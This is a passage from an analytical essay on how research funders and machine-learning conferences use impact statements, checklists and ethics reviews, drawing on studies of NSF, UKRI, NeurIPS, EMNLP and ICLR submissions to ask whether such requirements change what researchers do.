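Watts and colleagues attribute much of this gap to poor planning by people who meant well. A biologist might promise to recruit students from minority groups as field assistants, then advertise the posts in ways that don't appeal to them. Fieldwork is also hard for students who have to spend the summer earning money for their families. Such failures resemble the unintended decoupling Crilly and colleagues found in some companies.

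The true gap may be smaller. Watts and colleagues assume that researchers who didn't report an activity either didn't do it or did it badly, but they acknowledge elsewhere that many omissions probably reflect confusion about what NSF wanted reported. Some of the reports were also annual ones, written while there was still time to recruit somebody. But both explanations apply equally to teaching and public talks, which researchers reported more or less as promised. Recruiting was probably just harder to do. Teaching is already part of a professor's normal week, while recruiting students from unfamiliar places takes contacts, money and practice that many professors lack.

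Researchers kept the promises that were close to what they already did, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change research by asking for promises. A safeguard that required the forum group to learn a new technique or find a partner outside the university would be more like the promises that lapsed.

### Clearer guidance, same confusion

Watts and colleagues studied the years before the 2013 revision, and in 2015 they thought it was much too early to judge its effects. They hoped that NSF's new reporting rules would produce better records and that applicants would stop listing as many activities as they could. No equally detailed study covers proposals and reports from after 2013, so the best later evidence is a survey.

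In December 2025 the National Science Board published the first review of the criteria since 2011 (Seger, 2026, in the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology's *Washington Update*). *Policy Recommendations*, the board's summary of the review, reports that 96% of the NSF staff surveyed found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, and 53% found it clear for broader impacts. Asked how they weighed the two, 61% said they gave more weight to intellectual merit, 34% weighed them equally and 5% gave more weight to broader impacts. The questions were answered by 204 and 232 people, and the results estimate opinion among NSF staff rather than record how reviewers scored proposals.

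In 2011 the Board described the criteria as equally important, but it also found that everyone it consulted, including NSF's own program directors, gave more weight to intellectual merit. That had evidently not changed by 2025, and neither had the confusion that NSF admitted to in 2007. NSF's *Broader Impacts Focus Group Interview Protocol* for a 2024 study started from the premise that applicants and reviewers still lacked clarity despite the extra guidance.

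I would not expect a fourth explanation to succeed where three have failed.

Part of the difficulty is that a panel of ecologists has no shared training in comparing a museum exhibit with a database or a scheme for hiring students. They can usually agree on whether an experiment is sound, because they have all run experiments. The Board has also twice declined to tell them which kind of benefit matters most.

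### A new name and fewer reviewers

In the same report, the Board recommended that NSF "pursue renaming" the criterion "Societal Benefits". It wanted to stress that NSF should deliver benefits to the public, including national security and economic competitiveness. The new name would describe the criterion more accurately, but it would also make it a little less natural to mention harms, which "broader impacts" can include.

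The proposal seems to have had no effect on practice so far. In February 2026 NSF told the Board that its reforms would draw on the report but would start with the rules on reviewers' conflicts of interest (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). On 24 April the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the Board without explanation (Scientific American, *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*). In November FASEB thanked NSF for reaffirming its established merit review process in the second draft of its new grant rules (*Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology*, 2026).

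The cut from three reviewers to two took effect much faster. In a memo to staff, *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process*, NSF (2025) explained that it had a backlog of proposals from a 43-day government shutdown and far fewer staff to handle them. Cobb reports that by February 2026 NSF had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier. NSF staff are meant to supply a review only in the rare cases where the program officer fails to get two from outside.

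NSF has not changed the criterion, but having fewer reviewers could still weaken its effect. If, for illustration, one reviewer in four takes broader impacts seriously, a proposal has a 58% chance of getting at least one such reviewer when there are three reviewers and a 44% chance when there are two.

Other changes in the memo may matter more. Panel summaries should now normally be no longer than five sentences and need not comment on each criterion. The summaries that Watts and colleagues studied already left out many activities, and future ones will probably leave out more, which will make the study harder to repeat. NSF also discourages program officers from negotiating with applicants before an award, except where a funding decision or legal compliance requires it. Program officers could previously use those negotiations to ask for a better outreach plan. And NSF now prefers to commit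 a grant's full funding at the start rather than renew it in instalments, which removes a later occasion to ask whether the promised activities took place.

Nobody can yet know whether these changes have altered what researchers do. The rule dates from December 2025, and the first projects that NSF selected under it have barely begun. Their reports will start to show any effect in 2027 at the earliest, and it will be hard to separate from the effects of shrinking staff, disrupted budgets and new priorities in the same period.

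### Britain and Ireland

Britain's research councils introduced a similar requirement in 2009. Applicants wrote up to two pages, called Pathways to Impact, on who might benefit from their research and what they would do to make that happen. They could also request funding for these activities, which made their plans easier to carry out.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which had by then absorbed the councils, dropped the document from March 2020. It said impact had become a core consideration throughout the application, so applicants no longer needed to write about it separately. The government presented the change as a cut in bureaucracy. Neither explanation shows whether the statements had worked. An evaluator could in principle have tested this by comparing projects from before and after the change, but the first Covid lockdown began the same month and stopped most public events, whatever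 researchers had planned.

Britain kept a different incentive in the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that determines much of universities' core funding. Panels score case studies of the effects of past research, which accounted for 25% of the result in 2021. Unlike applicants predicting future effects, universities must provide evidence that the effects occurred.

That freedom can lead researchers to exaggerate. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (2017), Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed about 50 academics at one British and one Australian university. Many said that researchers exaggerated the impact they expected, and some regarded the statements as little better than fiction. They felt they had to exaggerate because their competitors did. The interviews can't establish how common exaggeration was, and academics who resented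 the requirement may have enjoyed disparaging it. But people rarely volunteer that their own profession embellishes grant applications, so the admission deserves some weight.

In a risk statement, the same competition would encourage applicants to understate risks. Reviewers may find this harder to detect than an inflated promise, which they can at least read in the proposal.

*How to evaluate ex ante impact of funding proposals?* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2020) analysed what reviewers for Science Foundation Ireland had written about applicants' impact statements. The reviewers favoured tangible, short-term effects, especially commercial ones. They often discussed scientific impact, although the section was supposed to cover the economy and society. They wrote more concretely about what applicants planned to do, such as working with a company, than about the results that might follow.

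Ma and colleagues conclude that funders should specify the kinds of impact they want and pay more attention to the process than to predicted outcomes. Their advice fits the American evidence, in which vague claims of benefit to society were the only category that appeared less often in funded proposals. But if reviewers reward partnerships and plans because these are easier to judge, applicants will supply them whether or not anyone benefits.

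### Did it build staff, skills and careers?

Defenders of the criterion can reply that counting activities project by project misses a slower change. *NSF and Public Accountability* (2011) contends that "with some grumbling" scientists got used to thinking of their research as having a societal impact as well as scientific merit. Many of the people the Board consulted in 2011 agreed that the criterion had changed how researchers think about the scientific process. On this view, the requirement gradually gave universities outreach staff, scientists who know how to work with the public, and careers in which such work counts.

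The most convincing evidence of change is in staffing. Broader impacts professionals exist largely because of the criterion, although direct funding was also needed. In 2011, 14 years after the criterion took effect, a large majority of those consulted still thought universities could do more to help researchers meet it. NSF then began to encourage universities to coordinate their researchers' broader impacts activities. It later paid for a national network of these professionals and, in 2018, for a centre at the University of Missouri to support and train them.

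University offices that help with broader impacts could plausibly fix the problem that Watts and colleagues found. A biologist who needs a field assistant for one summer can't build a relationship with a distant community college, but an office that serves 50 biologists can. In American companies, Kalev and colleagues found larger gains in diversity where somebody was responsible for it, which also supports the defenders. But nobody has compared grants at universities with and without such an office. Without that comparison, the offices might equally be the kind of visible commitment that Edelman described, and might help professors write better plans more than they help them carry those plans out.

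The evidence on skills is mixed. Watts and colleagues found that researchers' descriptions of their activities varied enormously in originality, enthusiasm and detail, so some researchers had clearly become good at describing them. But nearly half of the NSF staff surveyed did not find it clear how to assess the results of these activities.

Defenders of the criterion have a weak case that it has changed scientists' careers. In 2015, 18 years after NSF introduced it, Watts and colleagues, who support the criterion, wrote of a generation of scientists who had worked to engage the public "despite limited incentive from their peers", their universities or the review process. They saw signs of a generational shift, such as scientists blogging and raising money from the public, though often with little incentive. Social media and crowdfunding spread widely in those years, so the criterion may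 have had little to do with the shift.

### Extra activities or different research

The Board's 2011 principles allow researchers to achieve broader impacts through the research itself, through activities directly related to it, or through activities that complement it. An applicant can therefore satisfy the criterion without changing any experiments. Most researchers will leave their experiments alone, since changing them might weaken the half of the proposal that counts for more.

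As far as anyone has measured, the broader impacts criterion has mainly changed what researchers do alongside their research. Even this gain is uncertain, because much of the activity was teaching that would have happened anyway. A museum talk or a summer student, however beneficial, counts as no change on the five-level scale for changes that bear on risk.

The criterion could still have influenced which projects researchers proposed. An engineer choosing between two equally interesting problems might have picked the one with an obvious use, and NSF might have preferred that proposal too. None of these studies would have detected either effect, because they compared activities, not research questions. ASTC, an association of science centres and museums, evidently thinks the effect on selection has been small. It argues that great public benefits have often been a by-product of excellent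 research, and that NSF would choose differently if it gave the criterion full consideration. The association has an interest in the answer because its members host a lot of outreach, but the Board's survey supports its complaint that the criteria are weighted unequally.

NSF may now be moving towards funding research and broader impacts work separately. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), writing as the agency's acting head, promises that researchers who choose their own topics can pursue them "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives", and that programmes to train scientists will form a distinct portfolio. NSF has a precedent in the geosciences, where from 2001 it funded efforts to broaden participation separately from research grants. Specialists might well run such programmes better than a biologist who also has a laboratory to manage.

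That solution would not work for safety. A separate team can teach high-school students about language models on the forum group's behalf, but it can't remove the names from the group's training data after the group has released the weights.

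## What did machine-learning researchers write when statements were compulsory?

NSF applicants write mainly about benefits, in proposals that outsiders can rarely read. In 2020 the AI conference NeurIPS required something closer to a risk statement. Authors had to discuss possible harms as well as benefits, and the conference published the statement with each accepted paper. Thousands of research teams had to write about the consequences of their work, with little guidance and very little at stake. NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after a year.

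### The 2020 rule

In its call for papers, NeurIPS required a statement of each paper's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". The statement did not count towards the page limit. According to NeurIPS's *FAQ* (2020), authors also had to include it in the final version of an accepted paper.

Authors had little other guidance. The paper template offered four bullet points, and the organisers referred authors to a blog post by Brent Hecht, who had proposed a similar rule with colleagues in 2018. If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that a statement was not applicable. Prunkl and colleagues complain that the organisers never explained precisely what the statements were for. An author who thought the aim was to catch unethical research would write something different from one who thought it was to encourage reflection.

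NeurIPS asked reviewers to check whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately, but it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. A separate ethics review, also new that year, covered papers that reviewers had flagged. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 of more than 9,000 submissions reached the ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. For nearly everyone else, a careless statement had no visible consequence. The loss from getting caught with a thin statement, *L* in the earlier model of the author's choice, was close to zero, so an author who cared only about saving time had no reason to write more than a few sentences.

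### What the authors thought of it

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers reached through email lists, Slack channels and social media, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. The vast majority of the submitters spent less than two hours on the impact statement, and 31 wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, report from the same survey that just under half spent less than one hour.

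Attitudes ranged from interest to derision. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote. Another called the statement one more burden on overworked researchers. Some felt unqualified to judge the effects of their work, as the nanoscience applicants in Britain had. But some supporters of the rule said the thinking it required was the most valuable part.

More than three quarters of the submitters believed that nobody had taken their statements into account, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them. Yet 43% felt confident that their statement was adequate. These answers are consistent if submitters had concluded that almost any statement would be acceptable.

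The survey had only 37 respondents, who chose to take part. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so we can't use the survey to determine whether most authors resented the rule. The finding that few spent as long as two hours is more reliable because such a large majority spent less.

### What they wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. They counted the words and sentences in each statement, and read every statement of 60 words or fewer to decide whether its authors had effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". Their collection leaves out rejected papers, which made up about four fifths of submissions.

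Statements averaged 169 words and about seven sentences, with a median of 138 words. They ranged from two words to 4,337. The longest was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

Ashurst and colleagues classified 185 statements, or 10%, as opt-outs. Some were hard to classify because they said that a statement was not applicable and then described applications anyway. Of 74 ambiguous statements, they counted 45 as opt-outs. Counting none would give 7% and counting all would give 11%, so most authors wrote something under either count.

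The differences between fields were much larger, as the table shows for the fields with the highest and lowest opt-out rates.

| Field | Papers | Opted out | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Among applications papers, impact statements averaged 265 words in health and 166 in computer vision. The computer vision average is surprisingly low, since the field's research is used for face recognition and other kinds of surveillance.

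To measure the balance between good and bad effects, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative". The average statement had 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". It also had 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They acknowledge that this method is crude. For example, it would miss the benefit in a statement that a model will help doctors diagnose cancer, because none of those words are on the list.

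Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed the themes of 300 statements, in a study summarised by Ashurst and colleagues. Some researchers left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly, or said that there were none. Others discussed only the effects on their own technical field. Bias was the most common societal issue, discussed in 24% of statements, followed by robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 10% discussed the environment and 6% discussed labour. Some researchers also recommended ways to reduce harm, though recommending that others act did not commit the researchers themselves to anything.

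The opt-out rate varied little by type of employer. It was 11% for academic papers, 7% for company papers and 9% for collaborations, though the company figure represents just eight papers. Statements were longer in papers whose authors all worked in the US than in those from China (182 words against 135), but writing in English may have taken the Chinese authors more effort.

Employers could also affect which harms authors were willing to discuss, and counting opt-outs would miss this. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, found signs of such an effect in later papers. At ISMIR 2024, a conference on music information retrieval, 13 of the 29 substantive ethics statements discussed copyright infringement. Among 25 prominent papers on AI music, 20 of which had an author from industry, 13 had an ethics statement and only two discussed copyright. Barnett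 and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of acknowledging possible infringement. The samples are small and the two sets of papers differ in other ways, but copyright is an obvious risk for a company that trains a model on other people's songs.

### Predictions and results

Prunkl and colleagues listed the benefits and harms they thought such a rule might bring. Their article is dated February 2021, after the conference, and they already knew that some reviewers had complained about the quality of the statements. Ashurst worked on both papers, so the later one is not an independent test of the list, but comparing the list with the evidence is still useful.

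| Possible effect | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Authors foresee effects sooner | No direct evidence |
| Authors or others act to reduce harm | No direct evidence |
| Authors reflect on their work | 90% wrote a statement, and some in the survey valued the thinking |
| The field sees which risks it agrees on, and works with outsiders | Privacy and bias were common themes; about 16% in the survey sought outside help |
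| Statements are of poor quality | Many were short or tilted towards benefits |
| Ethics comes to look trivial | Possibly, judging by the very short statements |
| Researchers resent the task | Some clearly did |
| Readers feel falsely reassured | No direct evidence |
| Researchers come to see ethics as an add-on | No direct evidence |
| The field becomes polarised | The survey split 56% to 44% against calling the requirement "broader impact" |

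The second row matters most here, but neither the statements nor the survey could provide the data for it. Finding out whether a group changed its research requires comparing its plans with what it later did. Ashurst and colleagues had only the finished papers, and Abuhamad and Rheault asked researchers about the experience of writing the statements rather than about changes to their projects.

Prunkl and colleagues were more successful at explaining why the statements might be poor. They expected authors under deadline pressure to put the time into the paper instead, especially if the statement had little effect on acceptance. They also expected researchers to emphasise benefits, as is standard in the field. Ashurst and colleagues add that some authors may have confused the rule with NSF's criterion of the same name, which would also explain the emphasis on benefits. Without a clear definition,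 authors invented their own. Some considered only new risks, some only immediate ones, and others wrote about reproducibility.

Authors often followed the hints that NeurIPS did give. Some worked through the template's four bullet points one by one. The organisers also provided an example with a statement of 191 words, close to the average length of the statements that authors went on to write, though this may be a coincidence. In the survey, 92% of respondents said that examples would have helped them most. Examples can show an author what a careful assessment looks like, but they can also provide text to copy. One respondent expected the statements to become pro forma as authors looked to earlier papers for "inspiration".

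### Does a short statement mean little thought?

A short statement can be appropriate. Someone who has proved a slightly tighter limit on how fast an algorithm converges may have nothing useful to say about society, and a page of speculation would waste the reader's time. Several respondents found the exercise speculative for this reason. Three quarters of theory papers included a statement even though their authors could have opted out, and it isn't obvious that this was better than opting out.

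But theoretical papers explain little of why the statements were so short. By Ashurst and colleagues' figures, the average statement was 169 words long, and leaving out theory and optimisation papers raises that only to about 180. Those two fields also accounted for fewer than half of the opt-outs, roughly 80 of 185. Even in papers about applications, where it should be easiest to imagine who might be harmed, statements averaged just 203 words.

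The length of a statement is a poor measure of the thought behind it. If the forum group had submitted its paper in 2020, the 12-word statement "The model can reproduce patients' names, so we have not released it" would have been more valuable than three paragraphs on the future of healthcare. Ashurst and colleagues could count the words and common themes in every statement, but did not assess whether each one identified the main risk of its paper.

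Defenders of the rule can also argue that it mainly benefited the writer. For example, a scientist might have realised while drafting the statement that the training data contained names, kept quiet about it in the paper, and handled the next dataset differently. Nobody reading the statement would know. This is plausible, and the respondents who valued the thinking give it some support. It is less clear that the rule prompted the work behind GPT-3's long statement. The paper credits individual authors with analysing threats and fairness, but OpenAI had its own reasons to study the misuse of its model and might have done this work anyway.

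Authors could learn only so much in the time they spent. An hour is enough to remember that forum posts contain names, but not to measure how often a model repeats them or to ask patients what they would mind. Most authors also talked only to their co-authors, who would tend to share their blind spots. The experiments were finished by then, so most of the benefit would have had to come in later projects, which none of these studies followed.

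Even a small benefit might have justified the requirement, because the statements took so little time to write. If each of 9,000 submissions took one hour, the field spent 9,000 hours, or about five working years. If one group in a hundred then handled its next dataset more safely, that would be 90 groups, or one for every 100 hours spent. The one in a hundred is an invented figure, and the real one could be zero. But mocking comments and short statements don't show that the requirement failed to justify the time, because it could have done so even if it changed almost nobody's behavior.

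Ashurst and colleagues caution against judging compulsory statements by a single year, since guidance and good habits take time to develop. That is fair, but NSF's experience gives little reason to expect that time alone would have helped.

### From a section to a checklist

In 2021 the new NeurIPS chairs replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. They had considered a survey of authors, discussions at a workshop and what other fields did, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. One question on the checklist was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?", and others covered matters such as reproducibility. Authors could put the discussion of impacts anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, but authors could use it for other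 material, such as another experiment.

The wording later changed. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces the 2024 checklist, which asks whether a paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts". The 2026 checklist, which Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) print in full at the end of *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, keeps this wording and has broader impacts as the tenth of its 16 items.

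Authors answer the NeurIPS checklist with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and a justification of one or two sentences, according to the instructions printed in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026). NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing. It asks reviewers to use the answers as one factor in their evaluation, and publishes the checklist with accepted papers. Authors must therefore complete the checklist, but they can answer "No" and explain why instead of discussing the impact of their work.

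NeurIPS's guidance is much better than it was in 2020. It lists examples of harm, such as disinformation and surveillance, and tells authors to consider what could happen if the technology works as intended, gives wrong results, or is misused. Authors should point out a "direct path" to a harmful application, but someone with a generic method for training neural networks needn't mention that it could help people make deepfakes faster. This limit deals sensibly with the complaint about speculative statements.

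The incentives are still weak. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will not look kindly on a "No" or "N/A" to the question on whether the abstract matches the results, and it gives a similar warning about reproducibility. It gives no such warning for the question on broader impacts. This protects people who write theoretical papers from having to invent harms, but everyone else can also see which answers they can safely neglect.

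The next item, the eleventh, might matter more for the forum group. NeurIPS asks whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and gives scraped datasets as an example. The group could satisfy the tenth item with a paragraph about privacy, which is a framing change at most, but to answer "Yes" to the eleventh it would have to describe something it had done, such as restricting who can download the weights. A reviewer could then check that claim against the release. The group could still answer "N/A" if it decided its model was not high-risk.

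### How authors answer the checklist

Three theoretical or statistical papers from 2026 show the range of answers on broader impacts. Xu and colleagues answered "No", explaining that they had discussed a benefit, less p-hacking (running or reporting tests selectively until a result looks significant), but no negative effects. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* answers "N/A" for almost the same reason, although under the guidelines "N/A" means that the work has no societal impact. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* justifies its answer by saying that its authors know of no "direct path", a phrase from the guidelines, to a specific impact.

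All three explanations are reasonable for papers like these, and Xu and colleagues' "No" is more informative than a vague paragraph would have been. But three papers can't show what authors usually do, and there seems to be no recent count of the answers at NeurIPS or ICML, another large machine-learning conference.

The best recent count comes from natural language processing. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference in the field. EMNLP uses a checklist from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which drew partly on NeurIPS's. Every author must answer the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Among the 1,809 papers in the main conference, Jinnath and Zhao found that 53% of authors dismissed potential risks.

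The 53% figure probably combines "No" and "N/A" answers. Jinnath and Zhao mention 223 cases of authors answering "No" to this question, about 12% of the papers, so most of the 53% presumably answered "N/A". That may well be the right answer for a study of medieval grammar, for example. But some authors who answered "Yes" pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations, so the share who discussed risks to other people may be lower than the remaining 47%.

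The explanations are better evidence of effort. Of the authors who answered "No" on risks, 17% left the justification blank, compared with 3% of those who answered "No" when asked whether they had disclosed their use of AI assistants. Authors may have expected somebody to care about their answer on AI assistants. Across all the questions, 45% of the justifications for "No" were blank or no longer than ten words, though Jinnath and Zhao accept that ten words can be enough.

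Comparing NeurIPS in 2020 with EMNLP doesn't establish that replacing the section with a checklist made authors less willing to write about risk. Only 2% of applied papers at NeurIPS that year, a category that included natural language processing, opted out, but a paper that described only benefits counted as taking part. The EMNLP question is specifically about risks, and the conferences and years also differ.

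Barnett and colleagues' study of music papers provides better evidence of what compulsion adds. At ISMIR in 2024, where an ethics statement was optional and did not count towards the page limit, 37 of 133 papers had one. These statements averaged 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020, where they were compulsory. Six of the 37 said only that an ethics board had approved the project. At NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, statements were compulsory, and 49 of the 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. Many were a single paragraph that closely followed the wording of the guidelines, and few went much beyond funding and how the researchers had recruited participants.

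Barnett and colleagues see this as formulaic compliance. But NIME's guidelines list funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare, and authors mostly covered those topics. Barnett and colleagues would like music conferences to require a full page, show authors good examples, and collect the statement a week before the paper so that it isn't an afterthought. They also want NeurIPS to reconsider its checklist, because they find it long and tedious and think few readers of the papers see it. An earlier deadline would give authors more time to think, but a week before submission is still too late to choose a different dataset.

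## Do authors change their research after an ethics objection?

Authors write their own impact statements, so they can leave out whatever they would rather not discuss. When a conference reviewer raises an ethics flag, the authors face a specific criticism while the conference is still deciding on their paper. This gives them more reason to respond than a checklist question that almost nobody reads.

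### From a flag to a decision

At NeurIPS, the reviewers who mainly judge technical quality can also flag ethical concerns. The conference then asks ethics reviewers, volunteers from a range of disciplines, to assess the risk and recommend ways to reduce it. Their advice isn't binding. According to the latest call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), the main committee alone decides what to accept, and papers are rejected on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. In its guidance for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS says that a paper "does not need to completely resolve the ethical risk" to pass.

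NeurIPS first ran ethics review at scale in 2021. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference conditionally accepted eight papers, requiring specific mitigations, and eventually accepted all eight. It rejected one other paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

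Whether a paper got a flag depended heavily on who read it. Only eight papers got flags from more than one reviewer. NeurIPS had also sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Many flags were also mistaken. When two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue about 35% of the time. Some reviewers had flagged a paper only because they disliked how it presented its results.

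The next year was similar. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 103 of 419 flagged main-track papers had no apparent ethical issue. In both years the organisers also searched for keywords such as "surveillance" to find papers that reviewers should have flagged but hadn't.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another machine-learning conference, has limited expert ethics review more tightly. According to ICLR, its programme chairs sorted through 190 flagged papers in 2023, and the ethics committee reviewed at least 20 in detail. The chairs gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. A researcher whose paper scored low might therefore hear about the ethical concern only from the reviewer who flagged it, not from an ethics expert.

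### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, studied what authors and ethics reviewers wrote for NeurIPS 2021. Impact statements were optional by then, and about a third of accepted papers had one. In a random sample of 231 statements, 26 proposed a way to reduce harm and five described one that the authors had carried out. Writing the statement may have done little to prompt even those five. One group presented its faster algorithm as a way to reduce the energy used in training, but the algorithm seems to have been the paper's purpose anyway. Authors often left harm reduction to practitioners or future research.

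Liu and colleagues also read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material to the paper, and only six recommended removing something. About half included a request to identify or discuss an issue, and 27% suggested steps towards reducing harm, though some of these steps were also requests for more discussion. One reviewer told a group it did not have to "fix" the two concerns, only explain how they affected the value of its model.

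Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and each time they were open to at least some of the suggestions. A few suggestions called for more than changes to the text. One group agreed to stop using 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn, and explained that it had used the dataset because an earlier paper had. But NeurIPS only checked whether authors had followed the advice when acceptance was conditional. Conditions can also be mild. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* describes seven conditional acceptances at its 2021 language-technology conference, most of which involved clarifying how the authors had handled research on human subjects.

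Nearly all the papers in Liu and colleagues' sample had been accepted, because the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public. Researchers whose papers were heading for acceptance had good reason to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues counted replies to only 31% of all the ethics reviews that year.

### Following papers after rejection

Nishi and colleagues studied what happens once that incentive is gone. They used ICLR because it publishes every submission with its reviews, including rejected ones. Of 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, 2,498 had an ethics flag, and 1,857 of those were rejected or withdrawn.

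The team then searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, for later versions. Authors often change a paper's title or add co-authors, so the search combined variants of the title with surnames and key terms from the abstract. It returned 6,618 candidate pairs of original and later papers, which the team ranked by similarity and cut to 601. They read all 601 and kept the 446 that were clearly the same project.

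For each pair, the team located the concern in the original review and compared the parts it affected in the two versions. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their judgements consistent, though they don't report how often they agreed.

| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the framing | 153 | 34% |
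| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

The bottom three rows add up to 76 papers, or 17%. These research groups went beyond rewording and removed identifiers, obtained consent or ethics-board review, added safety evaluations, or changed who could get the data. Three quarters of them changed both procedures and methods.

### What became of the concessions

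To find out why so few groups changed their research, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers. They chose 11 in which the research had apparently changed, eight in which it had not, and six in which the authors had already been following the practice in question. Many authors replied to reviewers at length and conceded part of the criticism during the rebuttal, when reviewers can still raise their scores. After a rejection, the next version of the paper often omitted those concessions. Nishi and colleagues don't report how many times this happened, and they picked the 25 papers for variety, so the pattern is only suggestive.

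Suppose a reviewer flags the forum paper over privacy, and the group offers to share the model's weights only with researchers who sign an agreement. ICLR then rejects the paper for weak experiments. The group improves the experiments, submits to another conference, and puts the weights online for anyone to download.

The next reviewers probably wouldn't object. In most of the 25 histories, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In the NeurIPS experiment, the second committee repeated three of the first committee's 23 flags, or 13%. Reviewers' technical judgements also vary a lot. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that two reviewers' underlying judgements of the same ICLR 2027 paper have a correlation of 0.19, where 1 would mean identical judgements and 0 unrelated ones.

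Under the earlier model of the author's choice, if the chance of a second flag is 13%, a safeguard that takes 40 hours is worth it only if dealing with that flag would take the group more than about 300 hours. Most flags require authors to write only a reply and perhaps a paragraph.

Nishi and colleagues also invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One called the resubmission "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". The third had cut a disputed part of the paper and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, yet described the central criticism as "really about my presentation". Three volunteers are too few to represent the field, but the third case shows how hard it is to infer motives from two versions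 of a paper, since a coder could easily have read such a large change as a response to the flag.

### The missing papers

Nobody knows what happened to 1,411 (76%) of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. Some groups may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be a bigger change than any in the table above. The next table counts such cases as changes and shows how the overall share depends on what one assumes about the missing papers.

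| Share of the 1,411 untraced groups that changed or dropped the research | Share of all 1,857 |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 17%, as among the traced papers | 17% |
| 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 42% |
| All | 80% |

The range is wide, but papers rejected for ordinary reasons also tend to disappear. Huang (2026, *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*) searched for 24,900 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2017 and 2025, flagged or not, and found that 71% never reappeared. At that rate, Nishi and colleagues would have traced about 535 papers instead of 446. If the flag caused authors to abandon all 89 of those additional papers, the overall share of groups that changed their research would be 9% assuming none of the other missing groups changed anything, and 21% assuming they changed as often as the traced ones.

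The difference may have nothing to do with ethics. Huang used a different search method, and 1,100 of the 2,498 flagged papers came from the 2026 conference and had little time to reappear. Flagged papers may also be weaker on average. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers compared with 20% of all submissions, but the conference also accepted a smaller share of the flagged ones. Low scores alone strongly predict withdrawal. Arbuzov and colleagues report that at ICLR in 2025, authors withdrew 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth of papers and almost none of the top tenth.

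Some of the missing papers probably did reappear. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) traced 680 (54%) of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, after those papers had had years to appear elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues ranked candidates partly by how closely the titles and abstracts matched, which made a group that had replaced its dataset and rethought its question harder to recognise than one that had changed nothing. The 17% is therefore probably too low for resubmitted papers.

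However, the main finding would be reversed only if most of the 1,857 groups had changed or dropped their research, which would require about 60% of the missing groups to have done so.

### What to compare the 17% with

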